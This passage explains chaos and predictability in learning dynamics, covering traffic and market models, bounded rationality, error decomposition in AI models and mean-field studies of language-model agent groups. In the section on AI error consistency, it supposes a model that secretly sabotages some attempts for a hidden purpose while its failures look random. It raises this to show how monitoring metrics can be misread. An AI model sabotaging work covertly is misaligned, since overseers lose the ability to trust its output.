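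The share of runs that settled ranged from all to none depending on α and Γ, so no single percentage describes how common chaos is. Chaos was the norm in competitive games when players had long memories, and it was rare when the players' interests were aligned. With aligned interests, play usually reached one of several resting points, sometimes after a long stretch that looked chaotic and suddenly ended.

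For games with a very large number of moves, Sanders and colleagues calculated where stability ends. If p players have unrelated payoffs, play can settle only when

α/β > √(e · (p − 1))

where e is about 2.718. The threshold is 1.6 for two players, 2.3 for three and 4.9 for ten. However quickly the players forget, a large enough number of them will be unstable. Exactly zero-sum games change even more abruptly. With two players any forgetting at all is enough for play to settle, but with three or more it takes a definite amount.

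Galla and Farmer estimate from experiments that people's ratio of α to β is about 0.03, far inside the unstable region for unrelated payoffs. But the ratio varied considerably between games. The people in those experiments also had only a few moves to choose from, and the formula may not apply to such small games. When Sanders and colleagues simulated five players with four moves each, play settled at somewhat lower ratios than the formula predicts.

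Their test for chaos was also indirect. They counted a run as chaotic if it had neither settled nor started to repeat after 500,000 steps. They say Lyapunov exponents confirmed chaos in most such cases, but they did not present those results. Even a run that settles may not have reached a Nash equilibrium, because any memory loss moves the resting point slightly away from one.

The larger question is whether real games resemble random tables. Galla and Farmer suggest that financial markets do, because total payoffs in their chaotic games alternate between calm periods and bursts of large changes, as market prices do. But very large changes are much rarer in these games than in markets. Many real games also have a structure that a random table lacks. On the two roads, for example, a driver's travel time depends only on how many others chose the same road.

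### Drivers who overshoot

That structure does not guarantee stability. In the traffic formula, each day multiplies a small gap between the main road's share and its equilibrium value b by

1 − a · b(1 − b)

When b is two thirds, the factor is 1 − 2a/9. At a = 3, the gap shrinks to a third of its size every day. Above a = 9, the factor is below −1 and the corrections overshoot, as they did with the eight traffic services. Since a grows with the population, a learning rate that works in a small town can keep traffic in a city from ever settling.

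At a = 20, traffic that starts from an even split soon repeats three values for the main road's share, about 94, 6 and 100 per cent. Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke proved that any continuous rule for one variable that has a three-day cycle also has infinitely many trajectories that never settle into a cycle. The traffic therefore meets the definition of Li–Yorke chaos, which guarantees that irregular trajectories exist but not that drivers are likely to be on one. Any commuter who noticed the three-day pattern could still forecast this particular traffic perfectly.

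Researchers who study learning in traffic games often prove chaos in this sense, so their results need careful reading. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) prove in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* that learning can be chaotic even in a large, diverse population whose members have strongly aligned interests. Learning then drives the population away from the equilibria that are best for society, and everyone does worse. So neither aligned interests nor a mixture of different learners is enough in general to prevent instability.

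### A ring of equilibria

Perhaps these learning rules are just badly designed, and a better one would reach equilibrium in every game. Milionis and colleagues looked for a game that defeats every rule at once. They used a variant of rock-paper-scissors that Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens published in 1986. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Ben plays 1 | Ben plays 2 | Ben plays 3 |
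| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann plays 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Ann plays 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Ann plays 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine cells are equilibria. We can visit all six and return to the first by changing one player's action at a time, and every mixture along the way is also an equilibrium, so the equilibria form a six-sided loop. The space of all strategies, by contrast, is a four-dimensional solid with no holes.

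Suppose that a rule brought every starting point into a thin ring around this loop within some fixed time and kept it there. Lay an imaginary rubber band along the loop. In the solid space, we can shrink the band to a point without breaking it. Now let the rule act for that fixed time on the band at every stage of its shrinking. The rule is continuous, meaning that it takes nearby points to nearby points, so the result is again a band that shrinks smoothly to a point. But this time the whole process takes place inside the ring, where a band that goes once round the hole cannot shrink to a point. So there is no such rule. (Milionis and colleagues make the argument with the Conley index, an algebraic description of an attractor that records holes of this kind.)

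The theorem depends on how convergence is defined. Milionis and colleagues require the Nash equilibria to be exactly the states to which play can keep returning when small disturbances occasionally nudge the players, however small those disturbances are. This is much stricter than requiring every trajectory to end at an equilibrium.

A simple rule meets the weaker requirement, even in this game. Under this rule, the players move straight towards one chosen equilibrium, at a speed proportional to what they could gain by changing strategy. They stop when nobody can gain, so every trajectory ends at an equilibrium. The rule still fails the strict test, because the states in the hole can keep recurring. A series of nudges can carry the players round the loop and off its far side, and they then cross the hole to return to the chosen equilibrium. The theorem proves only that no rule passes the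 strict test, although the paper's abstract states that under any rule, some starting points do not end up at an equilibrium.

The game is also unusual because its loop of equilibria depends on exact ties between payoffs. Milionis and colleagues prove that in games without such ties (nondegenerate games), the rule of heading straight for one equilibrium passes even the strict test.

They then show that when the ties are broken, a form of the impossibility still holds for approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small tolerance by changing strategy alone. With payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, they calculate that the set of approximate equilibria keeps its hole until the tolerance reaches a value somewhere between 0.09 and 0.12. For smaller tolerances, the impossibility holds even after slight changes to all 18 payoffs.

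The strict test now requires that play be able to keep returning to every approximate equilibrium. Once the ties are broken, the players can head for one exact equilibrium and stay there. That equilibrium is also an approximate one, but the rule fails the test because play doesn't keep returning to the others. The 0.09 is therefore not an unavoidable error for learners.

The theorem also covers only deterministic rules without memory, in which the current strategies alone determine what happens next. Random rules can do better. In 2006 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell described one that is almost certain to converge to an approximate equilibrium. Foster and Young's hypothesis-testing players follow another such rule.

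### What players would have to know and compute

The rule of moving directly toward an equilibrium is of little use to real players, because someone must first find it. Two older lines of work explain why finding an equilibrium is hard.

One obstacle to reaching equilibrium is limited information. Hart and Mas-Colell call a learning rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments may depend on the player's own payoffs and on what everyone does, but not on the other players' payoffs. Most learning rules that people could actually follow are uncoupled, including the multiplicative weights update. In 2003 they showed that no smooth, deterministic, memoryless uncoupled rule can guarantee convergence to equilibrium, even in games with only one equilibrium.

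Suppose Ann can't gain by changing her strategy. If she doesn't know Ben's payoffs, she can't tell whether he could gain by changing his, so she can't tell whether they are at equilibrium. A rule that keeps her still at equilibrium must therefore keep her still whenever she can't gain by changing. Near an equilibrium where both players randomise, Ann then reacts to Ben's deviations but never directly to her own. Likewise, in matching pennies, the change in Ann's log-odds depends on Ben's probability y and not on her own probability x, so nothing pulls her back to the centre.

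Equilibria can also be hard to compute. In 2006 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou, among others, published proofs that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in the class PPAD. Every problem in this class has a solution that can be found by following a trail from a known starting point, but the trail may be exponentially long, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works. If some easily computed learning rule reached equilibrium quickly in every game, we could find equilibria quickly by simulating the players. So unless every problem in PPAD can be solved quickly, any easily computed rule must be very slow to reach equilibrium in some games, if it reaches it at all.

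Milionis and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle in games without ties is computational difficulty. They conjecture that even constructing a rule that passes their test is PPAD-hard. If they are right, the limit is a practical one, because a computer with enough time could always find an equilibrium.

Ann and Ben spiral outwards in plain matching pennies because of the way they learn, not because of either difficulty. The game is zero-sum, so Ann can infer Ben's payoffs from her own, and both can work out the equilibrium in seconds.

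### A learning rule that spirals inwards

A small change to the rule is enough to fix this. In "optimistic" learning, players respond to a guess about the next round and not just to the last one. They take the latest payoff and assume that it will change again by as much as it just did. In place of the latest payoff, the update then uses

2 · (latest payoff) − (previous payoff)

In matching pennies with ε = 0.5, Ann again starts at 60 per cent and Ben at 50. After 14 rounds, both players are within one percentage point of an even chance, whereas Ann was 34 points away by then under the ordinary rule. The extra term makes each player turn a little before the other does, so their play spirals inward instead of outward.

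Milionis and colleagues list several methods of this kind that provably converge in zero-sum games. Much of the interest in them comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fake data, such as images, and another tries to detect it. These contests are much harder to analyse than matching pennies, and Cheung and Piliouras warn that optimistic methods can also make play in them settle at points that are not equilibria. The convergence guarantees do not extend to games in general, where the PPAD result still applies.

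The payoffs, the players and the starting odds are the same under both rules, but the equilibrium forecast is right for one and badly wrong for the other. The forecaster therefore has to know how the players learn, which the description of the game doesn't include. The economist Robert Aumann wrote in 1987 that, after early failures, a carefully designed experiment had confirmed the equilibrium prediction for zero-sum games. Cheung and Piliouras argue that if people really do settle into equilibrium, they can't be learning by the standard no-regret rules.

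## How limited reasoning affects predictability

Equilibria can be too hard for a computer to find, let alone a person. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon argued that theories of choice should allow for such limits on reasoning. In his account, which he called bounded rationality, people often settle for an option that is good enough instead of finding the best one. Arthur (1994) adds in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* that even a perfect reasoner can't deduce the best choice if it depends on other people who may reason badly, so everyone has to guess what the others will do.

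Limited reasoning may make a group harder to predict, since a forecaster might hope to solve for the equilibrium if everyone reasoned perfectly. It may also make a group easier to predict, as Foster and Young's slightly imperfect players were easier to predict than their perfectly rational ones.

### A cheap forecast and an exact one

*A Rational Route to Randomness* (Brock and Hommes, 1997) gives an example in which limited reasoning makes a market harder to predict. Farmers grow a crop that takes one season, so they must decide how much to plant before they know the price. Each farmer can either assume that last season's price will continue or pay for an exact forecast.

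Hommes (2005), in *Heterogeneous Agent Models*, sets out the equations. Supply rises by s for each unit of forecast price, and demand falls by d for each unit of actual price. Let x be the gap between the price and its equilibrium value, and n the share of farmers who use the free forecast. Next season's gap is

x′ = −n · s · x / (d + (1 − n) · s)

Hommes uses s = 1.35 and d = 0.5. If every farmer uses the free forecast, each season multiplies the gap by −2.7. A high price leads them to plant too much, which pushes the next price too low, and then they plant too little. If half of them buy the exact forecast, the factor is −0.57 and the swings die out. The swings grow whenever more than about 69 per cent of farmers use the free forecast.

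Before the fee, the exact forecast earns a farmer (s/2) · (change in price)² more than the free one. The share of farmers who choose it for the next season is

1 / (1 + exp(−β · [(s/2) · (change in price)² − C]))

The intensity of choice, β, measures how readily farmers switch to whichever forecast has just earned more. With C = 1, the exact forecast pays for itself only if the price has changed by more than about 1.22. Starting from a small gap with β = 5, the equations give:

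| Season | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price minus equilibrium price | 0.10 | −0.26 | 0.68 | −1.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Farmers who then choose the exact forecast (%) | 1 | 1 | 12 | 100 | 50 | 1 |

Near equilibrium the two forecasts are almost identical, so few farmers pay for the exact one, and the price swings grow. By season 3 the swings are so large that almost every farmer buys the exact forecast, which brings the price back to within 0.001 of equilibrium. Farmers then stop paying for it. After about six quiet seasons the price is again around 0.1 from equilibrium, and another burst of swings begins from a slightly different starting point.

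When β is low, many farmers buy the exact forecast even when it isn't worth the fee, which keeps the price steady. Just below β = 0.78, the share using the free forecast at equilibrium reaches 69 per cent. Above β = 0.78, the price first alternates between two values, then follows more complicated patterns, and at high values of β it becomes chaotic, with a positive Lyapunov exponent. Even an outsider who knew every equation could then predict the price only as far ahead as the precision of their measurements allowed.

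So the farmers become harder to forecast as they get better at choosing between forecasts. Their reasoning is limited only because exact forecasts cost money. If these were free, the price would settle at any β. The price would also settle if farmers always switched to the better forecast, because it would then return exactly to equilibrium. In that case, though, the slightest random disturbance would start the swings again.

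The result also requires the market to be unstable when everyone uses the free forecast, which here means that s is greater than d. Branch (2002), in *Local convergence properties of a cobweb model with rationally heterogeneous expectations*, showed that a third option, a free forecast that also uses older prices, can remove this instability if it gives those prices enough weight. The model also assumes that someone can sell an exact forecast, although the seller would have to know what every farmer believes.

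### The El Farol bar

In Arthur's example, based on a Santa Fe bar called El Farol, nobody can buy an exact forecast. One hundred people decide each week whether to go to the bar, which is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 of them turn up. They can't consult each other, and they know only how many came in previous weeks. As on the two roads, any forecast that everyone shared would turn out wrong because they acted on it.

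Arthur simulated this. He wrote several dozen simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week", "the average of the last four weeks" and "the same as five weeks ago", and gave each person a few of them at random. Every week, each person used whichever of their rules had been most accurate. After he assigned the rules, the simulation was deterministic.

Attendance kept fluctuating, but its average converged on 60. Regular cycles soon disappeared, because people who noticed that every third week was crowded stayed at home in those weeks. On average, 40 per cent of the rules in use predicted more than 60 people and 60 per cent predicted fewer, although the rules in each group kept changing.

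Arthur explains the average attendance by people switching to rules that have been accurate. Suppose 70 per cent of the rules in use predicted a crowd for some time. Only about 30 people would come, so rules that predicted about 30 would look accurate, and more people would start to follow them and go. He admits this argument is hard to make exact. It also requires some variety in the rules, because if every rule predicted fewer than 60, all 100 people would come every week.

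Eduardo Zambrano later analysed the problem as a game and showed that this way of learning makes the long-run pattern of attendance resemble the game's Nash equilibria. Players randomise in all of these equilibria, which is why a deterministic simulation produces attendance figures that look random. Someone with a list of everyone's rules could still calculate next Thursday's attendance exactly, but the people in the simulation don't have that list, so the limit on their predictions is a practical one.

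### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Limited reasoning can help a forecaster if people's mistakes are regular. One plausible regularity is that people make a mistake less often when it costs them more. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey built this into game theory in 1995 with the quantal response equilibrium. Each player chooses action i with probability

pᵢ = exp(β · uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β · uⱼ)

where uᵢ is the expected payoff of action i, given the probabilities with which the other players actually choose, and the sum runs over all the player's actions. The farmers choose between forecasts by the same formula. Play is in equilibrium when every player's probabilities fit the formula at once. If β is zero, everyone chooses at random, and as β grows, the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium.

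The two kinds of equilibrium can give quite different forecasts. Suppose Ann wins 4 if both coins show heads, 1 if both show tails and nothing otherwise, while Ben wins 1 whenever the coins differ. In the Nash equilibrium, Ann shows heads 50 per cent of the time and Ben 20 per cent. Ann's larger prize for heads doesn't affect her own play, because her probabilities have to make Ben indifferent between heads and tails. In the quantal response equilibrium, Ann shows heads 72 per cent of the time and Ben 39 per cent when β = 1, and 68 and 25 per cent when β = 3. Ann's larger prize now makes her show heads more often, as it presumably would a real player.

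Another strength of the theory is that it can be tested. In this game no value of β makes Ann show tails more often than heads, so a record of her doing so would refute it. But a forecaster has to estimate β from earlier play, and a value that fits one game may not fit the next. Like a Nash equilibrium, a quantal response equilibrium is a resting point that players may never reach.

### Drivers who forget

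Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022), in *Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games*, studied whether drivers on two roads reach such a resting point if they gradually forget old travel times. They added a memory loss σ, between 0 and 1, to the traffic formula:

x′ = x^(1 − σ) / [x^(1 − σ) + (1 − x)^(1 − σ) · exp(a(x − b))]

Drivers weigh all their past journeys equally when σ = 0, which gives the earlier formula, and consider only the latest journey when σ = 1.

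When drivers forgot nothing and reacted strongly, with a = 20 and an equilibrium share b of two thirds, the traffic was chaotic in the Li–Yorke sense. With σ = 0.6, traffic that starts from an even split soon alternates between about 8 and 100 per cent on the main road. Bielawski and colleagues proved that if a is large enough, almost every starting point leads to a two-day cycle of this kind when b lies between

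(1 − σ)/(2 − σ) and 1/(2 − σ)

Outside that range they found chaos. For the two roads, drivers therefore need a memory loss above one half to rule chaos out.

Forgetting makes this traffic easy to forecast, but it also makes the resting point less stable. Without forgetting, traffic on the two roads settles as long as a is below 9, but with σ = 0.6 it settles only if a is below about 5.9. The main road's average share in the two-day cycle is also about 54 per cent, well short of the equilibrium share. Forgetting can therefore make traffic more predictable while working against short journeys.

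It isn't clear what intensity of choice or rate of forgetting real drivers have. Bielawski and colleagues report that experiments often find a high intensity of choice, sometimes above ten. They also report that people reliably forget, but at rates that vary widely from game to game.

### Missing theory or noise

When a model of human choices predicts badly, the model may have missed a pattern, or there may be no further pattern to find. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, propose a way to tell these apart. They define a model's completeness as

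(naive error − model's error) / (naive error − irreducible error)

The naive error is the error of a crude rule, such as guessing at random. The irreducible error is the error of the best possible prediction from the information the researchers measured. A model with a completeness of 0 predicts no better than the crude rule, and a model with a completeness of 1 predicts as well as the measured information allows.

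To estimate the irreducible error, researchers need many answers to the same question. Suppose many people say how much each of 50 lotteries is worth to them. For each lottery, the researchers use the average answer from one part of the group to predict the answers of the rest. With enough answers, no formula based only on the prizes and the odds can do much better than these averages. Some error always remains because people value the same lottery differently.

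On data of this kind, Fudenberg and colleagues found that prospect theory was 92 per cent complete. In this theory, people can give too much or too little weight to probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. Faults in the theory caused almost none of its average squared error, which seems large at 68.43.

They also tested a model of how people imitate a fair coin. People who invent a series of tosses tend to switch between heads and tails too often, and the model uses this habit to predict the next toss. Always predicting an even chance gives an average squared error of 0.25, and the model reduced this by just 0.0008. The model was only 14 per cent complete, meaning that it achieved 14 per cent of the largest reduction possible from the earlier tosses. Even a perfect model would therefore reduce the error by only about 0.006, or roughly 2 per cent.

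*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, tests a model of how people play a game for the first time. In the model, some people choose at random, others choose the best reply to a random opponent, and others reason a few steps further. Each player had three possible actions, so random guesses were wrong two thirds of the time. In every game in the data, the model's most likely action was the best reply to a random opponent. In games where that action was much better than the alternatives, the model was wrong 28 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the best possible prediction. In games where no action was always worse than another, it was wrong 49 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for the best possible prediction. Shallow reasoning was therefore predictable in the first group of games, but in the second the model missed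 about a third of the possible improvement over random guessing.

The error is "irreducible" only relative to what the researchers measured. If they also knew how each person had valued other lotteries, they might predict the next answer better. Such error can therefore be a practical limit and is not evidence that human choices are random.

A high completeness score can also mislead. Fudenberg and Liang (2020) point out that if a theory could fit almost any behaviour, its success on the actual data is weak evidence that it is right. They therefore also measure how well a model fits arbitrary, invented behaviour, which the best models fit badly while still fitting real behaviour well.

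### A language model trained on human choices

The same concern applies to Centaur, an AI model that Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They further trained an existing language model on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over ten million choices. Centaur can predict choices in any experiment that someone can describe in words. Binz and colleagues report that it predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing psychological models did, and that it also worked on some new kinds of experiment.

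Science (2025) reported that several cognitive scientists were sceptical of Centaur. Critics found that it could recall far more digits than people can and produce superhuman reaction times, so they argued that it can't be trusted to explain how people think. Some still valued the collection of experiments used to train it. Whalen, in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*, notes that most of the data came from educated people in industrialised Western countries. Binz agreed that outside researchers needed to test the model.

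The superhuman results are evidence that Centaur doesn't share the limits of human memory and speed, so its predictions may fail where those limits matter. These results don't refute its accuracy on experiments like those in its training data. Even as a black box, Centaur could help measure how complete a theory is. If it predicts much better than the theory from the same information, the theory is missing something. If it doesn't, the theory might be nearly complete, or Centaur might be missing the same thing.

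Predicting individual choices well is also not enough to predict a group. In the farmers' market at β = 5, even a forecaster who knew exactly how every farmer chooses could predict the price only for a limited time, because the market is chaotic.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors in AI models

Errors in AI systems also vary in how regular they are. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave AI models the same task many times and split their errors into two parts:

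error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and approaches 1 if its mistakes are entirely inconsistent. A forecaster who has seen a consistent mistake once can expect it again. If the mistakes are inconsistent, the forecaster can estimate how often they happen but can't predict which attempt will fail.

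The models, all from 2025, included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. They answered science and general knowledge questions, fixed software and responded to questions about AI safety, usually attempting each task at least 30 times. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that came from inconsistency. Models reason longer partly because questions are harder, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were considerably less consistent.

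Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they erred less consistently, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Making these networks larger reduced bias much faster than variance.

Averaging several answers from a model makes the result more predictable. When Hägele and colleagues averaged E answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to 1/E and the bias stayed the same. But an agent that acts in the world often can't do this, because actions such as sending an email can't be repeated and averaged.

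They conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The measurements don't fully support this conclusion. Suppose a coding task has a single test, and a model passes it in a fraction p of its attempts. The average squared error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence is p. A model that secretly and skilfully sabotaged one attempt in ten, always for the same purpose, would score 0.9, so its failures would look highly incoherent even though each one served a goal.

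By the same arithmetic, a model's score can rise just because it succeeds more often, which might explain part of the trend for larger models on hard questions. This effect doesn't explain the finding about longer reasoning, since accuracy was similar in the long and short attempts.

The tasks also had clear right answers, so there was little risk that training had rewarded the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that if developers do reward the wrong thing, consistent error could dominate as models improve, because a more capable model would pursue the mistaken objective more reliably.

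## What can still be predicted about averages and large groups

Averaging several answers from an AI model cancels errors that vary between attempts. Averages over time can also be predictable in a chaotic system. A forecaster who can't tell what state the system will be in on a given day may still know how often it will be in each state.

### The long-run distribution of the logistic map

At r = 4, each step of the logistic map doubles the angle θ in x = sin²θ. If every angle is equally likely before a step, every angle is equally likely after it, because doubling spreads the angles evenly over the same range twice. In terms of x, this even spread of angles has the density

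q(x) = 1 / (π · √(x(1 − x)))

The share of steps that fall below a value c is then (2/π) · arcsin(√c). Of the map's steps, 20.5 per cent fall below 0.1 and another 20.5 per cent above 0.9, but only 6.4 per cent fall between 0.45 and 0.55.

Davies and Xiao (2024), in *Spectral theoretic characterisation of Markov chain convergence*, prove that any starting distribution with a density converges to q. If the starting density is reasonably smooth, the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/2ⁿ after n steps. The stretching that doubles an error in the trajectory also halves the error in the distribution. If a forecaster knows the starting value to within 10⁻¹⁰, the trajectory forecast is useless after about 33 steps, but about ten steps after that, q gives the odds of each outcome to within about a thousandth.

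Forecasting the average of the first thousand steps requires no measurement, unlike forecasting the thousandth step. The forecast is 0.5, with a typical error of about 0.011 because successive values are uncorrelated.

Some starting values are exceptions. A trajectory that starts at exactly 0.75, for example, stays there forever, but a value drawn at random has zero probability of being one of these exceptions. The density q is also unusual in having a formula. *Invariant density statistical quantifiers and a temperature for the logistic map* (2025) notes that the long-run density generally has to be computed numerically.

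### Weather, climate and ensembles

Climate is the long-run statistics of weather. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in Berlin on a particular day next July, since that is far beyond the limit on weather forecasts, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Predicting climate change means estimating how the distribution of weather will shift when conditions change, for example when the air contains more carbon dioxide. The equivalent in the logistic map is predicting how the long-run density changes with r.

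Chaos theory alone can't guarantee a good prediction of how averages will respond to a change. In the logistic map, for example, raising the parameter r from 3.82 to 3.83 turns chaos into a cycle of three values. Confidence that the climate responds more smoothly has to come from physics and records of past climates.

Weather forecasters use ensembles for the period between the first few days, when a single forecast works, and the distant future, when only long-run statistics can be predicted. They run a model many times from slightly different starting states, all consistent with the measurements. If 30 of 100 runs produce rain on Friday, the forecast is a 30 per cent chance of rain. They can check such forecasts afterwards, because it should rain on about 30 per cent of the days that get this forecast.

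The spread of the runs also shows when a forecast is weak, but only if the model is right. Suppose we measure x in the logistic map at r = 4 with an error of up to 0.001. If the measured value is 0.5, every run lies between 0 and 0.001 after five steps. If it is 0.1, the runs lie between 0.53 and 0.64. The measurement error and the law are the same in both cases, but the second forecast is about a hundred times less precise. After ten steps, the runs that started near 0.1 cover the whole range from 0 to 1, and the forecaster might as well use q.

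Averaging the runs into a single forecast can discard information in the ensemble. *Single Member Selection in Ensemble Forecasting* shows this with the logistic map at r = 4, rescaled to values between −1 and 1. After 100 steps, the average of the runs stays close to 0. Real trajectories spend most of their time near −1 and 1, so the average is near the least likely value. No starting value produces a trajectory that resembles this average.

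### Average play in games

Play in a game can be chaotic while its average settles. In the traffic formula, this follows from the log-odds of taking the main road, which change each day by a simple amount:

ln(x′/(1 − x′)) = ln(x/(1 − x)) − a(x − b)

If we add up T days of these changes, all the log-odds cancel except the first and the last. The average gap between the main road's share x and its equilibrium value b is therefore

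(first log-odds − last log-odds) / (aT)

*The route to chaos in routing games* proves that when a is large enough for traffic to be unstable, x eventually stays within a fixed range that excludes 0 and 1. The log-odds therefore stay bounded while T grows, so the average gap between x and b shrinks to zero. The average share is exactly b whether the traffic settles, cycles or behaves chaotically. For example, the three-day cycle of about 94, 6 and 100 per cent averages two thirds. The gaps cancel only if drivers forget nothing, which is why the average fell to 54 per cent with a memory loss of 0.6.

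In zero-sum games too, average play comes close to equilibrium if the learning rate is small, even as Ann and Ben's strategies spiral away from it. Theorists often describe this as convergence to equilibrium, which Cheung and Piliouras consider misleading. Their example is two competing political parties whose positions swing between extremes. The positions are moderate on average, but people have to live under the ones the parties hold at the time.

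*The route to chaos in routing games* cites a proof by Daskalakis and colleagues that even average play fails to converge under the multiplicative weights update in a particular game with three actions per player.

### Average traffic and average trips

A correct forecast of average traffic can still be a poor guide to how long people spend on the road. Suppose, as on the two roads, that travel times are proportional to traffic and every trip takes 12 minutes at equilibrium, which is also the shortest possible average. In the three-day cycle, the average driver needs about 18 minutes on the day when almost everyone takes the main road, 16 on the next day, and 32 on the day when almost everyone takes the narrower side road. The average over the three days is about 22 minutes.

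Each road takes 12 minutes on average over the three days, so a sensor on either one would not reveal the problem. But most drivers are on whichever road is jammed that day, so few benefit from the empty one. A single driver who ignored experience and always took the main road would average 12 minutes.

The cause is that travel time is multiplied by the number of people who suffer it, so the total depends on the square of the traffic. Relative to the best possible total, the long-run average is

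1 + (variance of x) / (b(1 − b))

The average of x does not determine its variance. If the two roads are identical, so that b is one half, and drivers react strongly enough, almost everyone switches roads every day. The average flow on each road is still exactly 50 per cent, but the average travel time approaches twice the optimum, the worst value possible. *The route to chaos in routing games* proves that this happens for any fixed learning rate, however small, if the population is large enough.

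This also limits a well-known kind of guarantee in game theory based on the "price of anarchy", the ratio of the total cost at the worst equilibrium to the lowest possible total cost. Here the ratio is exactly 1, so every equilibrium has the lowest possible total cost, but the guarantee doesn't cover drivers who never reach equilibrium.

### Mean-field prediction

An average can also cover the members of a group at one moment. If the members act independently, chance affects the average less as the group grows. When four people each toss a fair coin, the share of heads typically differs from 50% by 25 percentage points, but when 10,000 people do, it typically differs by half a point.

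A mean-field model takes this to its limit by treating the population as infinite. It leaves out each agent's identity and tracks only the share of the population in each state. The traffic formula is one example. This simplification works best when every agent is equally likely to affect every other agent.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) tested how well such predictions work for groups of language models. Their agents played the naming game, which researchers use to study how conventions emerge. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five encounters, and its instructions don't mention the rest of the group or call for a common word.

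All the agents in a group ran on the same model: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 or Qwen's QwQ-32B. Running thousands of agents directly would have been too expensive, but with two words and five remembered encounters, only 1,365 memories are possible. Flint and colleagues therefore extracted each model's probability of choosing either word for every memory and simulated groups from these probabilities. The simulations closely matched groups in which the models generated the answers themselves.

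### How groups differ from their members

Flint and colleagues compared the word an agent chose first, when its memory was empty, with the word that groups of 24 agents agreed on. They used eleven pairs of words, chosen because language models had shown social biases about them, and ran each group 1,000 times.

Interaction could amplify, create or reverse individual preferences. Single agents favoured "Mexican" over "American", and groups agreed on "Mexican" more often than single agents chose it. Agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" tended to agree on "African". Single Llama agents favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to agree on "gay".

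A forecaster could not have guessed the result by testing single agents either. All four models had almost the same initial preference between "her" and "his", yet groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT and Llama agents settled on "his". In a simpler naming game, where agents have a fixed bias that doesn't depend on what they remember, interaction only amplifies the bias. The other two effects come from how the models respond to their recent encounters, so a forecaster has to measure those responses too.

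### Why larger groups were easier to predict

In small groups, the first few choices often decided the outcome. If two of three agents happen to start with the same word, that word soon fills everyone's memory. In a large group, a few lucky matches hardly change the overall shares, and the models' systematic tendencies have time to take over. For GPT agents choosing between "White" and "African", the probability of agreeing on "African" rose with the size of the group:

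| Agents in the group | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groups that agreed on "African" (%) | 60 | 72 | 98 | 100 |

Above a certain size, all groups that reached agreement chose the same word from a given pair. That size depended heavily on the model and the word pair. Two agents were enough for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", while Qwen needed about 10,000 to choose between "Black" and "White". Large Llama groups never fully agreed when choosing between "old" and "young", or between "less" and "more".

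To explain these results, Flint and colleagues used a mean-field equation. Let xₖ be the share of agents with memory k, and let Pₖ(i, j) be the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. Then xₖ changes at the rate

−xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ · xⱼ · Pₖ(i, j)

The first term counts agents whose memory changes from k, and the double sum counts agents whose memory changes to k. For most models and word pairs, one or both words are stable outcomes. When both are stable, the empty memories that every group starts with lie in one word's basin of attraction, the set of starting states that lead to that word. The equation also correctly predicts the Llama groups that never agree.

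Such a prediction depends on the group's starting point. Where both words are stable, a large group that already used the less favoured word would presumably keep using it. Flint and colleagues let every agent meet every other and used only one model in each group, but real systems may limit which agents meet and may mix models. The researchers found the same effect of group size in a version where agents gave short reasons for their choices.

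A predictable outcome may still be unwanted. Flint and colleagues call a gap between individual and group preferences "collective misalignment", though they make no claim about which word a group ought to choose. A developer who tested one Llama agent and liked its preference would get the opposite from a large group, and more reliably as the group grew.

### When averages mislead

A system with several attractors has several long-run averages, and which one applies depends on where the system starts. An average taken over many starting points may therefore not describe any single run. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues found this dependence on starting point in groups of 50 language-model agents that tended to follow the majority (*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, 2026). On one question, groups that started evenly split always moved to the same opinion.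 When 70 per cent of the agents started with the opposite opinion, the group could settle on either one, and when 90 per cent did, it almost always kept the majority's opinion.

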